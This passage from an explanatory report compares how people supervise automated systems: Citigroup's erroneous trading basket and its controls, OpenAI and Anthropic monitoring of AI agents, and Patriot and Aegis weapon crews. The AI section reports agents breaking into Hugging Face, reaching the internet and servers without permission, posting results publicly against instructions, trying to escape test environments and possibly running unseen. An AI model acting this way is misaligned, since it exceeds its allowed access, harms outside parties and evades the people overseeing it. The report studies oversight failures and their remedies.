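| 09:07 | The trader sees an unexpected and growing short position | A monitor who had already called the trader |
| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the orders | None, because the operator could stop the orders |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team e-mails the covering desk | A colleague on duty who would answer |

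The trader checked the basket's value, but a data feed was missing, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was close enough to the expected number to look right. Other boxes showed the true value. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could override all the soft warnings with a single click. The warning about the total value was at the bottom and showed no figure, again because of missing data. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that showed a value of about $196 billion.

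This had causes beyond carelessness. A trader involved in a smaller incident in 2020 said that traders at Citigroup often saw such pop-ups. That August, internal auditors found that nobody monitored whether overrides in the same order system were appropriate. Warnings provide little control if one person can dismiss hundreds of them at once and nobody reviews the decision.

Citigroup's usual monitoring desk was understaffed, and one job there had been vacant for a year despite the firm's efforts to fill it. The desk covering for it mainly looked after outside clients and was busy answering their questions when European markets fell. Its staff called other trading desks and read newswires to find the cause, while the alerts on their own system pointed to a Citigroup order. They learned of the firm's involvement from a senior manager, after the trader had cancelled the order.

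Citigroup had two teams watching the market in real time, and neither helped to stop the order. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 main suspension alerts, so the team missed most of the order's value. It sent its e-mail 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The automatic controls did much better, stopping about 94% of the basket by value. Hard blocks, which the trader could not override, removed $248 billion of orders. The algorithmic trading system rejected another $7 billion and then suspended orders worth $163 billion after they had begun to trade. As part of its trading strategy, the algorithm was also set to spread its sales over the day, which gave the trader almost 14 minutes to correct the mistake. Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion, about 0.3% of the basket, when the trader cancelled.

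A hard limit on the whole basket would have stopped everything. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, later set at $4 billion, but London had none. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price moved by a set percentage. The covering desk's team had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. The control suspended only eight orders. FINRA's *Market Access* calls for firms to justify changes to their limits and make sure that temporary changes are reversed.

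Citigroup lost $48 million, and a major European share index briefly fell just over 4% below its previous close. The FCA and the PRA fined it £61.6 million in total. Within 11 days of the incident, Citigroup had added a basket limit in London, cut the maximum value of a single order from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price control to 5%. An alert monitor might have reduced the loss by calling the trader at 08:57, but the basket limit would have prevented it.

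Germany's regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's German subsidiary €12.975 million. The subsidiary had outsourced its algorithmic monitoring to London but remained responsible for it (Markets Media, 2024).

Regulators have also recently punished firms for poor follow-up. Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine* describes a 2025 settlement with the brokerage Velocity, whose written procedures did not specify when or how staff should escalate alerts to a senior reviewer. In 2026 the FCA fined Dinosaur Merchant Bank £338,000 over a new order system that its automated surveillance did not cover. The bank found the gap in October 2024 but did not properly deal with it until May 2025. Both cases concerned possible market manipulation, not runaway algorithms.

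### People or software as the trigger

Dave Lauer, a former high-frequency trader, argued after Knight's failure that people cannot monitor such complex systems. He wanted "computers monitoring computers", as WatersTechnology's *Should Kill Switches be Fully Automated?* reports. Knight's failure, which lasted 45 minutes, supports his argument, and so do Citigroup's hard blocks. The main argument for leaving the decision to a person is that a false stop can be expensive.

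A firm that stops a healthy algorithm gives up the profit it would have made. It may also leave a strategy half finished, with one share of a pair bought and the other not yet sold. If the firm has promised to quote prices continuously, other traders lose someone to trade with. Whether to accept these costs depends on how likely the fault is. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *C* the cost of a false stop and *L* the extra loss from failing to stop a real fault. Stopping is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means:

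p > C / (C + L)

If a false stop costs £50,000 and a missed fault costs £950,000, the firm should stop whenever the probability of a fault is above 5%. At a probability of 5%, 19 stops in 20 would be needless. But a trader who expects as much blame for a false stop as for a £950,000 loss will wait until the probability reaches 50%. Clearfield and colleagues suspect that regulation also makes firms delay, because firms fear sanctions for stopping when they have a duty to quote continuously. They want firms to be able to stop over a suspected fault without risking disciplinary action. Their article argues this case but doesn't measure how often fear of sanctions delays a stop.

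An automatic trigger removes the hesitation that comes from fear of blame, but it cannot check for an innocent explanation. A limit that needlessly stops an algorithm once a month, at £50,000 each time, costs £600,000 a year, so it is worth having only if it prevents at least that much in losses. Fixed limits are therefore best suited to events that are almost never legitimate, such as a $444 billion basket or an account at many times its limit. People are better at judging ambiguous cases, such as a modest loss on a volatile day, if the loss is growing slowly enough for them to investigate.

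Automatic triggers can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021, Citigroup switched off some duplicate checks in its order router, and a bug disabled the check for repeated orders as well. That May, the router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for one share. The firm's monitors received no alert because the broken check was supposed to generate it, and the exchange noticed the problem at 14:27.

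An IT support team stopped the orders by 14:45, after asking a trading desk for approval. The router had generated 1,066,493 orders by then. If the rate was constant, about 60% of them came in the 18 minutes after the exchange noticed. The PRA's notice does not break those minutes down, so the request for approval may have taken only a small part of them. The engineers were able to cancel the order but had to ask first. Standing permission to stop a single runaway order would have removed that step, and the trading desk could still have decided when to restart it.

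## Who supervises deployed AI agents

The companies that develop AI agents also have to decide who may stop a system without asking first, and no regulation as detailed as RTS 6 governs that decision. These companies use their own agents heavily, so an agent's designer and operator often work for the same employer, as they do in a trading firm. Sometimes they are the same person, such as a researcher who trains a model and then tests it.

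### The people behind the automated alerts

OpenAI uses software to monitor the agents its employees work with, and people review what the software flags. According to IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 of them raised moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were testing the agents by provoking bad behaviour. Members of two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation, reviewed these alerts. No real session reached the highest severity level.

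OpenAI's monitor raised about seven alerts a day, so one or two people could probably keep up if each review took an hour. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is a fairly weak test, because a monitor is most useful for finding what employees miss.

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes a monitoring system that leaves the final decision to the user. The company had let some employees use a model that could work alone for very long periods, but suspended their access after the model took unwanted actions. It restored limited access with a new monitor that reviews the whole session, pauses it if something looks wrong and alerts the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. Because the user wants the job finished, they may be too ready to call the alarm false, and OpenAI does not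 mention a second person who has to agree. It also does not disclose who ordered the suspension, how many people supervised the trial or whether anyone was on call.

Stopping an unwanted action late can achieve little. In one case, OpenAI staff had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it also submitted them to a public programming contest. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it.

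OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day its staff traced a much more serious incident to the company's own agents.

### Nine days to trace an attack

From 11 to 13 July, agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for the test to measure the models' full abilities. The table covers the people involved and is based mainly on the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

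| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI mentions no intervention |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents taking the test | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server | They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
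| 7 July | Nothing new | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was dealing with an intruder | It cut off the intruder's access |
| 17 July | OpenAI had learned of Hugging Face's public disclosure the day before | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | An alert revealed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Responders began to investigate |
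| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | They informed Hugging Face, and OpenAI blocked the test |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it, by which time it had been over for seven days. The company's supervisors did nothing to stop the attack while it was happening. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but outside investigators could not establish why.

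Hugging Face was quicker. It caught and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its staff had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still could not identify the model, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. OpenAI was running the model but did not know about the attack, and the alert that started its investigation concerned separate activity against its own systems. The companies made the connection when OpenAI's responders contacted Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them.

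Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The difference matters for staffing because on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI already had an alert, a largely correct diagnosis and people on call, but no one called a halt. On 5 July responders treated the problem as a compromised server. They repaired the server, and the tests resumed two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how significant it was that the agents were communicating with each other.

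The problem with the June advice was harder to see at the time than it is now, because a supervisor has to know what normal behaviour looks like, and agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. Security staff could recognise an intrusion, but judging whether a model had gone beyond its task also required someone who understood how the model behaved. OpenAI acknowledges that such incidents do not always fit its existing safety or security categories and can need specialists from several teams.

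Stopping the agents also took longer than identifying them. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of models mainly responsible. On 29 July, OpenAI found another version still in use and shut it down, so the company evidently had no complete list of what was running.

Another case took even longer to detect. On 18 June, an agent opened files belonging to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least 44 days later.

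### Who may stop a run

OpenAI has since given its on-call staff clearer powers. Monitoring software now pages them at any hour about the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, and they may end the experiment themselves. In June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

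OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a problem. If it meets both targets, an unresolved alert should lead to a pause within about an hour. The agents took almost 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrative control across several groups of machines, so a pause within an hour would probably have been soon enough. It would have been too late at Knight Capital, where the disaster lasted 45 minutes. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages do not answer promptly.

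OpenAI estimates, in hindsight, that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This shows only that someone would have received a warning, as someone already had on 27 June.

OpenAI does not say how many people share this on-call duty or how it trains them. Google recommends at least eight engineers for an on-call team at one site. If OpenAI's safety, security and research teams each kept a separate rota of that size, it would need 24 people, though they could do other work between alerts. OpenAI is still clarifying who may take the most consequential decisions, including isolating systems, notifying outsiders and approving a restart. A trading firm subject to RTS 6 must settle much of this in writing beforehand.

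OpenAI's nearest equivalents to independent risk control are a board committee and an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Both review safeguards, but OpenAI does not describe either as monitoring agents in real time. It also does not explain whether the on-call responders report to anyone outside the research teams whose experiments they may stop.

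### Reviewers and reassigned engineers at Anthropic

Anthropic now stops some agents before a person reviews the evidence. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes software that detects an agent trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This suits a test, because a false stop usually means little more than running the task again, while a missed escape could harm someone outside the test. Anthropic does not disclose who receives the alerts or whether anyone is available at night.

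Human review has also been a bottleneck in Anthropic's model training. The company trains its models partly on practice tasks that reward success, and a badly designed task can teach a model to cheat. Software flags suspect tasks, and a person decides how to handle them. By the spring of 2026, problems were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April, Anthropic paused changes to these tasks for about a month and required their owners to test and repair them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems and reinstated them only after they were fixed.

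Like OpenAI's on-call staff, reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects reviewers to work more closely with the tasks' owners. The owners can explain what a task is meant to do, but a reviewer who relies on their explanation may repeat the mistake of the compliance officers who believed whatever the programmer told them.

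Anthropic also temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers from training models to safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The effort began in April, so it was not a response to the July incidents, and it mostly strengthened defences rather than adding people to watch agents.

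The effort missed evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally had software review a sample of the records afterwards. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests. It had started looking because of OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, so finding and reporting the incidents took at most nine days.

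OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap, because it had concentrated on employees' coding agents and paid less attention to research. More reviewers would not have helped either company much with agents whose activity never reached a reviewer. (The bank whose surveillance did not cover its new order system had the same problem.)

### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can provide some of the independence that a company's own staff lack. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two employees and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and reviewed about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. METR was not paid but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

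METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is informative about the agents but contains little about the people supervising them. The agreed scope ended on 13 July and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. There is therefore no independent evidence on whether staff responded well or whether the new on-call rules will work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, although METR states that the removals did not affect its conclusions except where noted.

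The investigators also had to rely in other ways on the company they were investigating. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves. There was far too much material for them to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, including leaving out a large amount of data, that the investigators did not catch for some time. METR could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled it, though it noticed no case of this.

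METR also faced pressure because it depends on good relations with AI companies, and it is unusually open about this. It knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators again. This influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings. A trading firm's independent monitor is less exposed to this pressure because the law requires the firm to have one.

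According to The Decoder, METR told companies that in later investigations, outsiders should trace the causes of misbehaviour and judge whether the planned remedies would address them. That could take weeks or months, so METR suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts.

Outsiders can also look for weaknesses before an incident. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the companies' most capable internal models and non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge, as its *Progress Report* (2026) recounts. It published this useful warning in May 2026, less than two months before the Hugging Face attack. But the attack began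 on a Saturday, and a periodic assessment does not assign anyone to answer alerts at the weekend.

### Organisations that use other companies' systems

Most organisations that use AI agents did not build them. The people operating an agent may never meet the people who designed it, and the developer and the organisation using it can each assume that the other is monitoring it. Three incidents involving Anthropic happened under this kind of arrangement, after an outside evaluation environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic has since asked its partners to check the environment before every test and to use live monitoring that stops the test and alerts a person if an agent exceeds its scope.

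The EU's AI Act divides the duties between the "provider", which develops a system, and the "deployer", which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

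The EU AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk AI system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, support and authority, including the authority to stop the system. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

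These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that ranks job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they form part of regulated products, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent will usually fall outside both groups. The Act excludes most research and testing before a system is released, so Articles 14 and 26 would probably not have covered the July tests at OpenAI. It also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it sets no staffing rules for the armed forces' weapons.

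The main objection to Article 26 is that a company can comply without providing effective oversight. It can appoint an overseer, send her on a half-day course and write in her job description that she may stop the system. If she then has to check 500 decisions in an eight-hour day, she has less than a minute for each. The article sets no staffing ratio, response time or examination, and expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An overseer without enough time or training is still likely to be blamed for the system's mistakes, because she had the formal authority to stop it.

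Defenders of the duty can reply that an inspector can check whether an overseer has authority and support. The inspector can use the logs to see how many decisions she handled, and ask her when she last overrode one and what her manager said. A deployer that fails in these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Financial regulation began with similarly vague wording. RTS 6 requires only "sufficient" staff, but the FCA still made two firms promise to improve.

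This reply seems right, but it depends on inspectors who check more than the paperwork, preferably before an accident. They could start with an unannounced drill, timing how long the overseer takes to notice a simulated fault and stop the system. Knight Capital's compliance department was satisfied with the firm's written review of its controls, but such a drill would probably have revealed that the firm had no procedure for disconnecting its router.

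## The crews who supervise automated weapons

Armed forces decide for themselves how to staff their automated weapons, which the EU's AI Act does not cover. The US Army has done so with the Patriot missile system since 1984. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and several official bodies investigated, so the crews are unusually well documented. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, led an Army study of how the crews came to make these mistakes.

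### The people around a Patriot battery

Two people sit at consoles in a van called the engagement control station. The tactical control officer identifies what the radar has found and decides whether to engage it. The tactical control assistant helps interpret the tracks (the system's records of objects in the air) and fires the missile, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004).

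The van belongs to a battery, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. A tactical director at the battalion's control post gives orders to the vans. Permission to engage normally comes from an Air Force authority above the battalion.

In 2003 the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Patriot units, but an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). A battery under attack could also fire in self-defence without asking anyone.

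### Where a person can stop a shot

The table follows an engagement from detection to impact, using Hawley's description of the system.

| Point in the engagement | What a person can do | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| The system classifies an object | Check the classification against other information | The classification stands |
| The launchers are on standby | Leave them on standby | No missile leaves |
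| Decision to fire in semi-automatic mode | Authorise the shot | The system does not fire |
| Decision to fire in automatic mode | Halt the engagement | The system fires |
| The missile is in flight | Abort it | The missile continues to its target |

Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that the crew can let it run or halt it, but has few ways to influence its decisions while it runs.

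Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is crowded and it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, they needed it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrived too fast for people to control each step. Patriot reportedly had near misses with friendly aircraft but hit none, and the Army became overconfident in automatic mode.

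### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. The Patriot system classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and its screen showed the jet heading straight for the battery. The system sent an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen.

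The RAF's board of inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. It listed eight contributory factors, most of which arose outside the crew's van. The system's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although the known Iraqi threat would have justified much narrower criteria. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also had not loaded a second set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used.

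The crew had little help from the rest of the chain of command. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach the battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The RAF's board put it at about a minute, and thought that Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The crew might have been able to query the track by radio in a minute, but in 10 seconds they could do little more than accept or reject what the screen showed. According to the board, crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system,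 and their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

### An order that fired a missile

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The launchers could not fire while on standby, but if the system had a target, taking them off standby would launch a missile.

Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare for a shot. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the expected target,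 found a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

The director could have asked each battery to confirm its mode before changing the status of its launchers. That might have exposed the misunderstanding, but it would have taken seconds that the crews might not have in a real missile attack. A better design would have kept "get ready" and "fire" as separate commands in every mode.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the director because it thought there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight and says the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. He doubts the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an F-18. The director resembles the people in Elish's "moral crumple zone", who take the blame for failures they could barely control, although the director's own order set off the launch.

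The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for every shot. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission, and Hawley writes that the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for it to intercept.

Pilots had also begun to fear the batteries. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) describes a third incident, in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 and the F-16 destroyed the radar. Nobody was hurt. A pilot interviewed anonymously afterwards was relieved that Patriot had one fewer radar that could target friendly aircraft.

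### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

Patriot performed well against ballistic missiles in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reported that batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. But two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

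A large part of the difficulty was that real targets were so rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Suppose the system correctly flagged all nine missiles and wrongly flagged only one friendly sortie in 10,000. It would raise about four false alarms, and the share of alarms that were false would be:

4.1 / (4.1 + 9) = 31%

With one error in 1,000 sorties, 41 alarms would be false, or 82% of the total. A crew can therefore be unwise to believe every alarm, even from a very accurate machine. The example also counts each flight once, although up to 60 batteries might have seen it. The Defense Science Board thought batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

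The board concluded that a largely automatic procedure, run by operators trained to trust it, would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war. It recommended giving operators more control and found that a battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak connection to its own battalion. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) called communications a "choke point" and said air defence controllers needed better ways to speak directly to aircraft.

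### How the Army had prepared its crews

The general who commissioned Hawley's study described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks nobody can reliably stay vigilant under those conditions, which fits the laboratory research. He also found that the Army had made the job harder.

After the 1991 war, the Army staffed its Patriot crews with less experienced people and gave them less training. It often assigned inexperienced people to both the vans and the battalion's control post, so the battalion staff who double-checked a crew's judgment were not necessarily better prepared. Tests before 2003 had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but this information was not added to training or operating procedures. Crews continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

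Units practised air battles much as they practised setting up the equipment, by repeating fixed routines. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and considered Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. Crews who did well in the drills qualified for duty and thought they were ready for combat. Hawley argues that drills make people brittle in the same way as the software, because both can handle only situations that someone foresaw.

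Crews also moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Filling the two console posts around the clock takes about ten people, at the 5.15 per post calculated earlier. If each person stays for two years and arrivals are evenly spaced, the unit must train about five newcomers a year, and half the crew has less than a year's experience at any time. If each stays for four years, the unit can fill the same posts with only two or three newcomers a year, and the inexperienced share falls to a quarter.

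Hawley had some reason to interpret the losses this way, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the Army's board, the RAF's board and the Defense Science Board also criticised how the Army had trained its crews. None of this establishes how much difference better training would have made, because nobody could test an expert crew under the same conditions. A more experienced tactical director might well have remembered which mode the batteries were in. It is less clear that an expert crew would have saved the Tornado, because the transponder was faulty, the communications chain was broken and the crew had perhaps only 10 seconds to decide.

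### What the Army changed

The Army accepted that the system could be wrong and added further checks on decisions to fire. It began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and taught them to query the system to confirm or refute its classifications. It also tried out a fire coordination centre at battalion level, modelled on the command rooms of warships, because it no longer thought two people in a van should conduct engagements alone.

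From the autumn of 2005 to the summer of 2006, a unit trained to test this centre and new Patriot software. Hawley's team, which was evaluating the test, saw the unit complete its training events without reaching the required performance. Friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still too frequent during the test. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. In the 2010 financial year, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, similarly concluded about the next version that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' capabilities and training.

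In 2017 Hawley still thought the problem was only partly solved. Training had become more realistic but not much longer, and most of the changes were additions to old courses. Operators still left before they became truly proficient. In tests, they still made mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when events didn't follow the script. He wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this kind of work, since people are so poor at supervising a machine that rarely requires intervention. If he is right, longer courses will help only up to a point, and the Army also needs a system that gives crews more opportunities to intervene.

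Hawley's assessment is now nearly ten years old, so it may not describe today's crews. Still, the results from 2006, 2010 and 2017 suggest that the Army found it much easier to change the software and the syllabus than to keep skilled people in the job.

### Aegis and the captain's key

The US Navy's Aegis system dates from the same period as Patriot and also detects, classifies and engages targets, but its crews use it differently. They write "doctrine statements", if-then rules that set how the system treats a track based on its position, speed, course, altitude and identification signal. For example, a rule might classify a fast, low object as a hostile missile if it is heading for the ship and does not answer an identification signal.

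The crew prepares these rules before a deployment, using information about the weapons it is likely to face, and should update them when the ship moves to another region. The RAF's board wanted something similar for Patriot, whose criteria had been too general for Iraq. Some operators therefore do part of the design work, because their rules determine what the system will do later.

Aegis can go from detection to firing without human help, but the Navy requires a person to approve the shot. The crew builds this requirement into the system's rules, and a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch can physically disable the missile launchers. If the rules allowed automatic firing and only the switch prevented a launch, turning the key could fire missiles without anyone approving the shot, as the order to bring Patriot's launchers to ready did.

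The decision to fire traditionally belongs to the ship's captain, who may delegate some responsibilities to tactical action officers. Montgomery, a US Navy commander, contrasts this with the junior and inexperienced soldiers who operated Patriot. Apart from crew quality, the Navy was cautious because a missile fired by mistake in a disputed sea could start a wider conflict. The Aegis operators Montgomery interviewed also distrusted the system partly because they did not understand how its rules interacted, so not all of the caution comes from expertise.

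Montgomery also thinks the Navy relies too heavily on human approval. The paper opens with a fictional scenario in which a ship on a peacetime mission has its key turned off, and supersonic missiles hit it less than five seconds after the crew's alarm. A fictional scenario can't show how often this would happen, but the speed of such missiles supports the concern. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second. If radar detects it 20 kilometres away, the crew has about 20 seconds to understand the warning, get approval, turn the key and launch, and the interceptor needs some of that time to reach its target.

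### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The captain was in command and people decided to fire, which was the arrangement the Navy preferred.

The ship was fighting Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the military also used. The airliner was climbing in a commercial corridor and sending a civilian identification code. The crew wrongly associated the aircraft with a military code, called it on distress channels and received no answer. They then classified it as a hostile F-14 fighter. The captain relied on their reports and fired, believing he was acting in self-defence.

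The ship's computer records showed that Aegis had classified the aircraft correctly from its code and had tracked it climbing throughout. Another US warship, USS Sides, was 18 nautical miles away and had a less advanced radar, but its crew correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian flight. The captain of the Sides said in a 2000 documentary that the aircraft had met none of the criteria for a threat. The comparison is a little unfair to the crew of the Vincennes, because he was speaking 12 years later and his ship had not been in a gun battle. The admiral who led the official investigation thought lack of time had played a significant part.

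It is hard to show that Aegis crews are safer than Patriot crews. A locked switch stops a machine from firing on its own, but it does not help when the captain orders a shot based on false information. There are also too few incidents to compare accident rates, and the ships and batteries had different jobs.

The Patriot crew accepted incorrect output from their system, whereas the Vincennes crew misread data that was correct. Training supervisors to check a particular fact, such as whether the aircraft is climbing or descending, is therefore more useful than telling them to trust or doubt the system in general. Someone outside the immediate fight should also check that fact.

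### What the rules require of crews

The original 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, required these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh explain that it also called for rigorous testing of hardware and software, and for the services to establish training, doctrine and procedures. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended should end it or request further human input. Designers must also reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that could cause unintended attacks or loss of control.

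The Pentagon updated the directive in 2023, and the White House has since ordered another review. The Pentagon's duty of care binds commanders as well as operators, so commanders cannot leave all responsibility to the operator.

The 2012 requirements probably would not have prevented the losses of 2003. A weapon can alert its operators only if it detects a problem, and Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile without indicating any uncertainty. The crew exercised judgment, but they had too little information and were in the habit of accepting the system's classifications.

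Montgomery points out that the 2012 directive leaves "appropriate" judgment undefined. For about 20 years, an older American rule required "positive human control" of systems such as Patriot, but according to Hawley nobody ever clearly defined that term either. In his experience the rule had little effect, and officials could claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. A stricter rule might specify how many unscripted exercises a crew must pass, or how long its members must stay in the job.

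No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons fills this gap. The UN convention on certain conventional weapons restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, its member countries gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new measure.

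The experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference. The international campaign Stop Killer Robots wants the instrument to ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). To apply such a ban to a weapon like Patriot, governments would have to agree on whether a poorly trained crew with a few seconds to object has meaningful control. The laws of war already require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and take feasible precautions to protect civilians, whether or not a person approves each shot.

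## Engineers and technical specialists behind military systems

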